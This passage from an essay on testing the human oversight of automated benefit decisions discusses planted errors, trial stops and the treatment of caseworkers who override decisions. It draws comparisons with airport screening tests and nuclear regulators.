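Which errors an office plants matters as much as how many. It could plant two kinds that are equally hard to spot, one that costs the office money and one that costs the claimant money. If caseworkers correct 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, they are probably responding to what they think their employer wants, because a lack of skill would affect both kinds equally.

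Airports have run tests of this sort for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to see whether screeners notice, and undercover staff try to carry mock weapons through. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had got banned items past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the screening agency's acting head, so the result had consequences for the agency's leadership as well as its screeners.

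A trial stop tests whether the system halts when ordered to and whether the organisation accepts the order. The office asks an ordinary caseworker, without warning her managers, to use her power to suspend a batch of flags. It measures how long the payments software takes to respond, whether anyone countermands her, and whether claimants still get their money in the meantime. Google has run comparable exercises since 2006, deliberately disabling parts of its own systems to see whether staff can cope. But those exercises test recovery from a failure, and they provide little evidence about whether a junior employee could order a halt that her boss did not want.

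Finally, an office can track what happens to people who object. Suppose that within two years it moves 10 of the 40 caseworkers who override most often (25%) to worse jobs, but only 16 of the other 160 (10%). Some of the 40 may have been careless, so an independent panel should first judge their overrides, and the office should then compare only caseworkers whose decisions were equally sound. If the gap remains, other caseworkers have probably noticed it too.

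In 2018, an internal study at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked employees who had formally disagreed with the agency's decisions how they had fared. Many reported setbacks such as lower appraisals, though their answers can't prove that the dissent was the cause. Any test of oversight based only on current overrides can miss this deterrent, because an employee who expects a poor appraisal may never override a decision.

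These examples involve luggage, computer networks and reactors, and testing the oversight of AI will be harder in some ways. Gaube and colleagues note that the legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements, and a benefits office can't always tell which decisions were wrong, whereas an airport testing its screeners knows which bag contains the gun. The office could start with cases where the answer is clear, such as a wage record in which the employer made an obvious mistake. An outside body should choose the cases and keep the results, because a manager who knows the date of the test can lighten the staff's workload that morning.
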